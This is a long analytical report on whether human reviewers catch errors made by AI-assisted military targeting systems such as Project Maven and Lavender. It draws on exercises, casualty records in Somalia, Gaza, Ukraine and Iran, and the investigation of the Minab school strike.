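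In an image-analysis cell, the software would have to hide its box and label until the analyst had answered. At ten seconds per first answer, one analyst would need about 98 minutes for the 585 objects flagged in the 10,000-object example. The analyst would still know that the classifier had flagged every object, which is a kind of advice. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged objects would hide that, but would double the time to more than three hours. It would also find, on average, fewer than one of the ten missed launchers, because they are scattered among 9,415 unflagged objects.

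In experiments, explanations have sometimes increased over-reliance on the machine, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. If an explanation points to "launch rails at the rear of the vehicle", the analyst can check it by looking there. An explanation that the vehicle's movements over three weeks "match those of a missile unit" might take hours to verify, so the analyst would probably trust or ignore it without checking it.

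Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that reached a similar conclusion. In that review, the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could make misplaced trust more likely. Software could enforce verification by holding back a target until the analyst had opened a second source. This would guarantee only that someone had clicked on the source, unless the analyst also had to record something found only there, such as when a radar last detected the target.

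The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system. For a classifier, this would mean measuring its precision in the area analysts are searching and telling them the result.

A second model could also do some of the checking, but it may rely too much on machine advice, as a person might. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on assurances from a program that helps them. It also tests remedies used with people, including making the model commit to an answer first.

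### What a human check might remove

Of the 10,000 objects, the classifier flags 90 real launchers and 495 other objects. If the cadets' and civilians' error rates applied here, reviewers who passed 8.3 percent of the false flags would let through about 41, and reviewers who passed 18.2 percent would let through about 90. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers accept every real launcher.

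| Review | False flags left | Real launchers left | Share of remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 90 | 15% |
| Passes 18.2% of false flags | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Passes 8.3% of false flags | 41 | 90 | 69% |
| Passes 31.3% of false flags | 155 | 90 | 37% |

Even the weaker review helps a great deal, but about three in ten of the targets left after the stronger one would still be wrong. If commanders attacked every remaining target, they would hit 41 objects that were not launchers.

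The last row shows how much the result depends on which errors are counted. The 8.3 percent covers only cadets who switched to the wrong answer. If another 23 percent started with the wrong answer, as in the practice rounds, and the machine's advice confirmed it, the total would be 31.3 percent and nearly four times as many false flags would remain.

None of these rows is a forecast for Maven. Telling two kinds of aircraft apart with a guide is a different task from finding a launcher in a satellite image, and real analysts may be better trained, more tired or under more pressure than the cadets. Analysts usually see the label first, which could lead them to accept more errors, but they may also be able to check a radar image or phone someone near the farm, which could reduce that number. They will also reject some real launchers. If they rejected one in five of the 90 that the classifier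 flagged, 72 would remain, and the ten it never flagged would still be missed.

A second reviewer would help most if the two made independent mistakes. Then, if each passed 8.3 percent of the false flags, both would pass only 0.7 percent, or about three of the 495. But people often find the same images difficult. If the 41 objects the first reviewer wrongly passed are all lorries carrying long pipes, photographed from directly above, the second may well pass them too.

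## Results of military exercises and officers' accounts

In a military exercise, a whole staff works with software it might use in a war, whereas the cadets and civilians in the aircraft experiment answered a survey. Exercises have produced the best-known figures in favour of decision-support software, but most of these measure speed and output and give little indication of how many mistakes reviewers caught.

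### Twenty people and two thousand

The most cited result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven for targeting. Probasco writes that about 20 people performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. That cell dealt with urgent targets and is widely thought to be the most efficient in American military history.

In these exercises, soldiers practise the whole process, from finding possible targets and filtering out unlawful ones to firing at the rest. They start with basic simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets. Developers revised Maven in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so they learned of failures quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

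Scarlet Dragon aimed to speed up targeting from the start. MeriTalk reports that General John Cogbill of the corps said in 2024 that it began as a way to find potential targets with AI and pass them digitally to a shooter, "thereby shortening a kill chain". General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps in the early years, judged the project's leaders by how efficient targeting became.

Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets handled per hour or the time between spotting a target and firing at it. She gives no date for the result, no source for the comparison and no count of wrong targets. Her study is about how the Army and its contractors built Maven, and she considered the details of its use unsuitable for publication.

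In 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco dated the result to 2022, but they cite only the 2024 study, which does not give a year. They may well know the date from their work with the corps, which shared Maven data with the research team and let it attend training. The corps was also a formal partner in the research, so the measurement was not independent. The claim has become slightly stronger since it was first published. In 2024 the 20 people were said to have "matched" the old cell, but in 2026 they were said to have done work that "had required" 2,000, which implies that the old cell could not have managed with fewer.

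A fair comparison is difficult because the 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was firing at practice targets. Satellite imagery and communications also improved over those two decades, independently of Maven. Probasco does not explain what the 2,000 people did, or whether the 20 include the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers. If another 180 people elsewhere supported the 20, the saving would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold, which would still be remarkable.

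The missing count of wrong targets is the bigger problem for judging human review. Suppose both cells handled 200 targets a day, but 4 of the old cell's targets were wrong and 20 of the new one's were. The cells would be equally fast, but the new one would attack 16 more wrong targets a day. The new cell could just as well have made fewer mistakes, because its staff no longer copied coordinates by hand. The organisers could easily have counted the errors, because they knew where the practice targets were. The programme also hired the company MORSE to test the software continuously, so unpublished error rates may exist.

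Probasco writes that the Army's goal is 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the goal as 1,000 "tactical decisions" and does not mention quality. A team could reach that number by accepting every target. For the goal to measure how well teams review targets, the Army would have to count the dismissals and check how many were right.

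### The DASH trials

The U.S. Air Force has published more numbers from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these Las Vegas trials, software developers work with military operators for about two weeks to build small programs that help manage air battles. The first took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

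In the second trial, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In one case 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that changing one algorithm would have raised that share above 90 percent. The Department of War published the same figures.

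That is about 300 solutions per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 would be faulty. An officer who spent one minute on each of the 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours to check what one company's software produced in an hour. The officer would probably read a few at the top of the list, so the quality of the check would depend on how the software ranked them.

TWZ contrasted the Air Force's enthusiastic press release with a more measured account from an officer, who stressed that a human has to decide whether a plan is "the right thing to do".

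*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the third trial, held in September 2025. Six teams from industry and one from the Air Force unit that hosted the trial worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The teams' programs drafted courses of action, such as a route for a bomber and the refuelling, reconnaissance and cyber support it would need.

| | Second trial | Third trial |
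|---|---|---|
| Task | Find solutions to about 20 problems | Draft full courses of action |
| Time | One hour for over 6,000 machine solutions | Under a minute for machines, about 19 minutes for people |
| Workable machine options | "On par" with people; 70% in one case | 97% for the best software |
| Workable human options | "On par" with the software | 48% |

The task changed between the trials, so the table does not show that software overtook people over the summer. The speeds reported for the third trial are also slightly inconsistent. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said the machines were up to 90 percent faster, but a drop from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95 percent.

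Henley does not give the number of operators or problems, or say who judged the options and whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. The comparison also sets the best software against a typical human result. If seven equally good programs each produced workable options 85 percent of the time, and each submitted 30 options, the best of the seven would score about 93 percent on average by luck. Such luck could hardly explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent, but it could make the best program look better than it is.

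Although the trials are about human-machine teaming, Henley gives no score for people who used the software. Without that score, readers can't tell how human review affected the results. Reviewers would have improved on the best program if they had removed the faulty 3 percent of its options, but they might have made the result worse if they had replaced good options with their own. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites research in which people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone.

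Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs, in the third trial. The organisers monitored the outputs, but Henley does not mention any planted errors. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. In earlier Air Force tests, a program failed to account for cloud when choosing weapons, and a similar error might therefore have gone unnoticed here.

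### What officers say about trust

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American operator in the third trial, was sceptical at first but came to trust the software more after finding that some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions" that her team could build on. This sounds like a substantive use of the software's advice, since people still had to complete those solutions.

The Army artillery targeter whom Katrina Manson describes was also sceptical at first but came to trust the system. According to GZERO Media, he accepted one target after another with little insight into why the machine had flagged them. His growing trust might have been justified if the classifier had improved, but it might also have grown because nobody told him about the mistakes.

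In the 18th Airborne Corps, by contrast, many soldiers doubted at first that AI was any use for artillery, and one told a reporter that it didn't work. Those doubts faded with experience, and Probasco counts the soldiers' later decisions to switch off failing algorithms as "justified skepticism". Perhaps the difference was that these soldiers could see when the software was getting worse.

Lushenko studied trust more systematically in an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war, and rated each on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including precision, human control, civilian deaths and regulation, to estimate the effect of each.

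The officers' average trust, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. It rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest, and fell to 0.47 when the technology caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation also raised trust. The officers therefore did not simply defer to machines, and the law of armed conflict addresses much the same concerns as theirs.

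An officer can want a precise system without being able to judge how precise it is. One officer asked for "above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. The classifier in the 10,000-object example was about 95 percent accurate, but only 15 percent of its flags were correct. The descriptions that Lushenko's officers read stated the level of precision, while a reviewer in a headquarters would have to work it out. The descriptions also contained no mistakes for the officers to find.

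Lushenko applies his results to strategic decisions, although his scenario describes a technology that Army forces use. He argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests a further experiment for anyone who disagrees. He also cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors.

In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. A survey could therefore find plenty of scepticism in a headquarters that approves every proposal. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, also about his survey, treats slow approval of targets as a weakness that distrust can cause. Some of that delay is surely wasted time, but some may be due to officers looking for a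 second source.

Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's developers had counted six points in the decision cycle where people took part. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor. This was in 2023 and 2024, so the numbers may have changed. The count also gives all six points equal weight, although one careful reviewer near the end could be a better safeguard than three people passing on data.

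### A trial of the human check

Manson said that to show whether decisions are properly vetted, the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each one and how many sources it uses to confirm each target. Both figures would be useful, but a reviewer can spend ten minutes on three sources and still miss an error. To test whether reviewers catch errors, the organisers of a trial would need to plant some.

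The Scarlet Dragon exercise would be a good setting for testing whether reviewers catch errors, since its organisers already set out practice targets. They could park farm lorries among the launchers and label some of the lorries as launchers in Maven, remove a school from the no-strike list, or enter one intercepted phone call as three separate reports. Reviewers would need a way to discover each error, such as a radar image or a person they could phone. The organisers should also delete some correct detections, to see whether anyone notices a launcher that the classifier appears to have missed. All of this would have to happen in the simulated part of the exercise, before anyone fires live rounds.

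The planted errors should be rare, so that reviewers are no more alert than they would be in a real headquarters, but this means the trial must be large. If the organisers plant 20 errors and reviewers catch 14, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 percent. With 200 errors and 140 caught, the range narrows to between 63 and 76 percent, or somewhat wider if a few reviewers account for most of the misses. At an error rate of 2 percent, planting 200 errors takes 10,000 proposals. Twenty reviewers sharing the work would each need a little over eight hours at one minute per proposal, or about two working weeks at ten minutes.

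The organisers should assign teams at random to work with Maven or with older methods, and to have more or less time, while giving them all the same targets. Otherwise they could not tell whether a bad result came from the software or from the hurry. For each decision, they would need to record the following:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Everything on the reviewer's screen, with its age and origin | Whether independent information was available |
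| The sources the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the reviewer used that information |
| The reviewer's training and experience | Whether competence made a difference |
| The decision, with a brief reason | Whether the reviewer found the planted error or refused for some other reason |
| What happened after a refusal | Whether it stopped the attack or a superior overruled it |
| What the object really was | Which errors got through, and which correct proposals reviewers refused |

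Much of this record may be easy to collect. People have told Manson that systems like Maven tag every piece of data, so investigators can trace it afterwards. The main thing someone would have to add by hand is the reason for a refusal.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that the Pentagon's AI office pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands. These teams could run a trial that plants errors among the proposals reviewers check, preferably without reporting to the commander whose staff they were testing. They would need to publish both the share of planted errors that reviewers stopped and the share of correct proposals that reviewers refused, because a reviewer who refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

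Reviewers would still know it was an exercise, which might make them careless, or unusually careful because someone was watching. The evaluators could reduce this extra care by planting errors in routine training over several months. They could also test the same people again after six months of daily use. If the reviewers then trusted the software more but caught fewer errors, that would fit the change that Manson's account of the artillery targeter suggests.

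## The record of use in Iran, Gaza, Ukraine and Somalia

In a war, nobody has a list of correct answers against which to check reviewers' decisions about targets. Outsiders have to judge how well human review works from strike totals, casualty counts and what officers tell journalists. The evidence from the campaign against Iran is mostly totals, while the evidence from Gaza is mostly testimony. For Somalia, there is a comparison of civilian deaths before and after Project Maven was introduced, and for Ukraine, there is a large archive of strike videos.

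### Iran: one target every 86 seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. Newsmax, citing CSIS, reports that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

A rate of 1,000 targets a day means one every 86 seconds. At 500 a day it is one every three minutes or just under, and at 300 just under five. These intervals measure how often a strike happened, not how long somebody spent reviewing each target. A review can last longer than the interval if reviews overlap, just as aircraft can land at an airport every 86 seconds after flights of several hours.

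Staff had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, because planners can study fixed sites such as radar stations and headquarters for months. Teams also review targets in parallel, so the average time available for each target is the number of people reviewing at any moment, multiplied by 24 hours and divided by the number of targets they review that day. The table applies this formula to a day with 1,000 strikes, using invented numbers of reviewers.

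| Targets reviewed that day | People reviewing at any moment | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 | 20 | 29 minutes |
| 200, with 800 prepared before the war | 20 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 2,000, of which reviewers reject half | 20 | 14 minutes |

The last row is included because strike totals omit targets that reviewers rejected. A headquarters that rejected half of its proposed targets would have had less time to review each one than its strike total suggests.

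Early preparation doesn't guarantee a good check either, because a file that was accurate when an analyst wrote it can be out of date by the time of the attack. This apparently happened with the school in Minab that American forces hit on the first day.

The later pace may be more informative, since a force runs out of prepared targets and has to find new ones. The time available for review also depends on the kind of target. The White House total includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, and the industrial sites at least would have allowed a slow review.

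To work out the true review time, researchers would need to know when each target entered the list, when someone last checked it, how many people reviewed it and how long each spent. They would need this for both rejected and struck targets. They would also need to know what counts as one target, since an airbase with ten hangars could be one or ten. The Pentagon does not seem to have published any of this. Both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax.

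The White House claims that every target was a legitimate military target, while *The New York Times* and other outlets have reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Even a 1 percent error rate across 13,000 targets would mean 130 wrong targets.

### From 1,000 targets to 5,000

The much-repeated claim that language models raised American capacity from 1,000 targets to 5,000 comes from officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who gave the figures to Katrina Manson for her book. Accounts of the claim differ. GZERO Media writes that Maven can "process" that many targets. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that relays an excerpt from the book in *WIRED*, has American forces "hitting" them, and adds an earlier increase from under 100 targets to 1,000, which it credits to computer vision. *Point, click, destroy* cites a single official for the fivefold gain and refers to targets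 that America can "identify and hit".

GZERO Media and Hvylya both give the numbers per day. 5,000 targets an hour would be 120,000 a day. The daily rate is easy to mistake for an hourly one because the Army's separate goal of 1,000 decisions is per hour.

American forces cannot have been "hitting" 5,000 targets a day. At that rate, they would have struck the 13,000 targets in Iran in less than three days, but they took 38. Even on the first day they struck just over 1,000, about as many as officials say computer vision alone had made possible. The campaign therefore provides no evidence that language models increased the number further. Aircraft and missiles were probably scarcer than processed targets.

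It is also unclear how a language model would speed up targeting so much. According to an essay quoted in the blog post *Not Claude, (◉‿◉) Maven* (2026), analysts use language models to search and summarise reports, and the models do not detect targets, combine sensor data or match weapons to targets. Klare describes a larger role, in which commanders use Claude with Maven to list targets by type and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

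Both accounts mainly describe reading, sorting and writing. Faster paperwork alone could raise output fivefold only if paperwork had taken at least four-fifths of the time spent on each target and the software had cut it to almost nothing. That is conceivable, given Drew Cukor's complaint that his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. But if reviewers stop reading the original reports, part of the gain comes from checking less.

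### Gaza: testimony and denial

Israeli officers have described their work in more detail than American officers have, though nearly always anonymously. They talk mainly about the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023, said that year that his forces used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said a machine produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021, and the military attacked half of them. Reviewers may have rejected the other half, or the air force may have run out of time. The military said it struck 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 440 a day, close to the later American pace in Iran.

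The best-known figure for review time, 20 seconds, comes from an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. Six intelligence officers told him that the Lavender software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the military let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks.

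If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Confirming that the target is a man would reveal the error if a woman was using a militant's old phone, but not if his brother was using it or if the system had flagged a civil-defence worker with the same name. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about five working weeks.

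On this account, the approval was a nominal check. But the 20 seconds covered only the decision that a person was a target. Someone still had to locate the person, estimate the harm to others nearby, choose a weapon and order the strike, so a whole attack took longer. The short approval time does not necessarily show automation bias either, because an officer told to rely on the list may be following orders without much trusting the machine. Israeli personnel in the targeting experiments did not favour the software over human analysts.

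The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. *The Guardian* then reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown militants from data on known ones. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The talk is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses AI to identify militants, though it supports the claim that people decide.

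Later reporting focuses more on the rules that officers worked under. *The New York Times* found in December 2024 that the Israeli military had loosened its rules at the start of the war and let mid-ranking officers order attacks that might endanger up to 20 civilians. *The Washington Post* reported the same month that an officer had to approve the software's recommendations, and that people inside the military had argued about the quality of the intelligence behind them.

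Casualty totals cannot show what part software played in the deaths. *La mort par algorithme* (Moffett, 2026) cites United Nations figures of more than 15,000 Palestinians killed by the end of November 2023. It begins with two children who died when a 2,000-pound bomb exploded a few metres away and their building collapsed. Whatever part software played in choosing that target, a more accurate classifier would not have changed the size of the bomb.

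Neither side has produced a record of individual decisions. Accounts from six officers cannot establish how 37,000 reviews went, and a rule requiring analysts to examine every target does not show that they did.

### Somalia: before and after Maven

Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Maven's early use, on 18 November 2026. The study relies on Manson's book for the date the software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017, and compares the two years on either side. The numbers in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is calculated from them by simple division.

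| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

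The increase per strike is also uncertain. If 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, a gap that large would appear about one time in four even if the risk had not changed.

The rules changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the changes moved approval of strikes from the White House to lower-ranking commanders. This change in human review had nothing to do with software. Bot Mutiny also mentions the wider use of private contractors as a factor.

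The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so those months fall in the study's "before" period. Splitting that period at March 2017 would show whether strikes and deaths had already jumped by the autumn, in which case the new rules would be the better explanation.

The longer record in Somalia also suggests that policy influenced the number of strikes. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"), which relays an investigation by *The Guardian*, counts 219 American strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and 190 since Trump returned. Strikes fell sharply under Biden even though Maven was growing during his term.

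The software may not have been in use for long. Kraus writes in a Lawfare review that it "may as well have been in a closet" once the special operators had disconnected it. If they disconnected it early in the two years, the comparison provides almost no evidence for or against Maven.

Airwars's main finding is that there is no evidence the technology reduced harm. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI makes strikes more precise, since greater precision should reduce deaths per strike. It does not mean that Maven caused more harm. Without the software, the later strikes might have killed 60 civilians or 100, and a simple comparison of the two periods cannot show which. The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, gives the order of events correctly, but a hurried reader may take it as a claim about cause. The article itself calls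 it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the reply as reported gives no figures, and the article includes no response from the Pentagon. The American military's counts have long been far lower than those of Airwars. In early 2020, U.S. Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). The command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019.

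Al Jazeera reports that the command has since raised its figure to six deaths, while Airwars estimates up to 170. Some of the gap may come from the military counting dead men as combatants. If reviewers use the same loose standard before a strike, their mistakes will not show up in the military's figures.

### Ukraine: shared maps and drone video

Ukraine's best-known system is Delta, a digital map developed by volunteers and the defence ministry. It combines drone video, satellite pictures and reports from soldiers, and units can open it on a tablet near the front. A related tool called Avengers marks vehicles in drone video, much as Maven's classifiers do. The ministry has said that Avengers detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, though that figure can include the same tank many times.

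Another program, Kropyva, calculates firing data for artillery. GIS Arta proposes which gun should fire at which target, so people often compare it to a ride-hailing app.

These programs support an attack but do not order it. By most accounts, a commander at a battalion or brigade post watches the drone video and gives the order, while the crew of a small attack drone may choose its own target within an assigned area. The Ukrainians also decided whether to fire at the "points of interest" they received from American intelligence. On some newer drones, the pilot selects a vehicle and software steers the final approach in case jamming cuts the link. The pilot may then be unable to call the drone back.

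A Ukrainian reviewer can have better information than an analyst with a single satellite image, because a drone can stay over a vehicle until someone is satisfied about what it is. Most vehicles near the front are military, so the software is also more likely to be right when it flags one. Even so, Maven's algorithms struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Firing at a wreck wastes a shell, which is a much less serious error than firing at a farm lorry in an occupied village.

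Ukraine also keeps an unusual record of results. Units submit video of their strikes to earn points, which they can exchange for new drones, and officials check the footage. Researchers with access to the footage could estimate how often a strike hit a real military vehicle. They could not count the attacks that commanders called off, because units have no reason to report them. The scheme also does not appear to reward anyone for refusing a doubtful target.

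### What outsiders can observe

Monitoring groups can often establish where a strike hit, who died and what a building was used for. If many strikes hit the same kind of wrong target, outsiders can reasonably infer that reviewers are missing something. But they can't tell from the damage whether an officer studied a target for an hour or approved it immediately.

Even an official admission that AI played a part adds little information. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, Central Command's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, said later that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets.

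The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) names Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian known to have died in strikes that the military acknowledged were AI-assisted. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, the military concluded in late 2024 that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. These accounts establish a death and a general role for the software, but not whether Maven proposed the particular target or what the reviewer saw.

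The 2019 attack near Barisha, Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi is better documented. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

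The software correctly detected a vehicle. Someone then judged it a threat, and if Barakat's account is true, that judgment was wrong. The public record does not show how long the commander had to decide, or whether anyone looked for evidence about who was inside. Without the detection, the vehicle might have driven past unnoticed, so a correct label can still lead to a mistaken attack.

Secrecy explains much of what is missing from the record. Lawfare notes that Maven was exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. But the military may not have the missing information either. According to The Independent, Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI in the February 2024 strikes. That is odd if Maven tags its data as thoroughly as Manson's sources claim. Either the tags never reached the strike records, or nobody had looked them up.

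## What investigations of mistaken attacks found

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Analysts, lawyers and a commander had reviewed the target. Investigators have since tried to work out what the reviewers knew.

Most of the findings have reached the public only secondhand. In September 2026 Bloomberg published an account from people directly involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry, and Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* relays that account in detail. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's findings, so outsiders can't tell what these people left out, or whether any of them wanted to shift blame to the software, the database or recent staff cuts.

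The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that by mid-October the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, and it seems to have released nothing since. Draft defence bills in both chambers would force it to hand over the report. The House version sets a deadline of 30 days after the inquiry is completed, so it has no effect while the Pentagon keeps the inquiry open.

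Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Bloomberg counted 123 dead children.

### How the school stayed on the target list

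The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security in March 2026, places its separation from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, and the site gained a fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls decorated in blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years.

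Guard buildings remained next door. Iranian online maps show living quarters for a missile unit about 150 metres away, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The attack hit at least five buildings in the Guard compound. Planners therefore had reason to be interested in the block, but they were mistaken about one building on it.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them, Bloomberg's sources said. The note went into a system not connected to the central database planners later used. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays much the same finding from an earlier *Los Angeles Times* report. Bloomberg and the *Times* may have spoken to the same officials, so their agreement adds only modest evidence.

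The central database still listed the school as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at U.S. Central Command reportedly used this Defense Intelligence Agency listing to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

The Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming first assault, which left staff less time to settle the targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets in days, work that had previously taken weeks or months. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The old listing went into Maven with the others, and the school was among the targets recommended for the first day.

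Three sources told CNN that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings reportedly concerned targets in Iran generally, and it is unclear whether any mentioned the school.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran describes the intelligence differently. According to The Straits Times, the mission found that the United States had relied on information suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true if planners believed the commander was in what they took to be a Guard building. A recent picture could have corrected the belief about the building, but planners would have needed a recent sighting of the commander to check the belief that he was there.

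The missiles struck during morning lessons. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Just Security counts three missiles on the compound, while Bloomberg's sources counted two on the school and its grounds. Public accounts do not establish whether anyone assessed the first hit before the next missile hit.

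### Which reviewer could have found the error

About three dozen people took part in the process before the first launch. The table applies the working test to the main roles. The inquiry is unpublished, so the entries on time and authority are partly inferred from what people in such jobs normally do.

| Reviewer | Information from outside the target file | Time, competence and authority | Could they have found the error? |
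|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who wrote the 2019 note | Images of the changed site | Had the skill, but apparently could not correct the central database | Yes, and did |
| Staff who maintained the database | The 2019 note, had the systems been connected | Years to act, and presumably the authority | Yes, most easily |
| Imagery specialist | A current picture, if someone asked for one | Had the skill, but little time | Yes |
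| Target planner | Current pictures and public information about the school | Little time, but could question the target | Yes, by asking when anyone had last checked |
| Military lawyer | Probably none | Trained in law, with authority to object | Only by asking how old the evidence was |
| Civilian-harm specialist | A separate study of the surroundings | Trained for this task | Quite possibly, but took no part |
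| Commander | Answers from the staff | Full authority, but little time for each target | Only by sending the file back |
| Launch crew | Probably none | No means of judging the building | Almost certainly not |

Just Security places the likely failure in target development, the second phase of the targeting cycle, and argues that a lawyer who relied on the old listing would not have discovered the mistake. The commander had to determine whether there was enough intelligence and whether the staff had taken adequate precautions for civilians. These were the right questions, and for Minab the answer to both was yes, but a commander who hears only "yes" cannot tell whether the latest picture is a week or ten years old.

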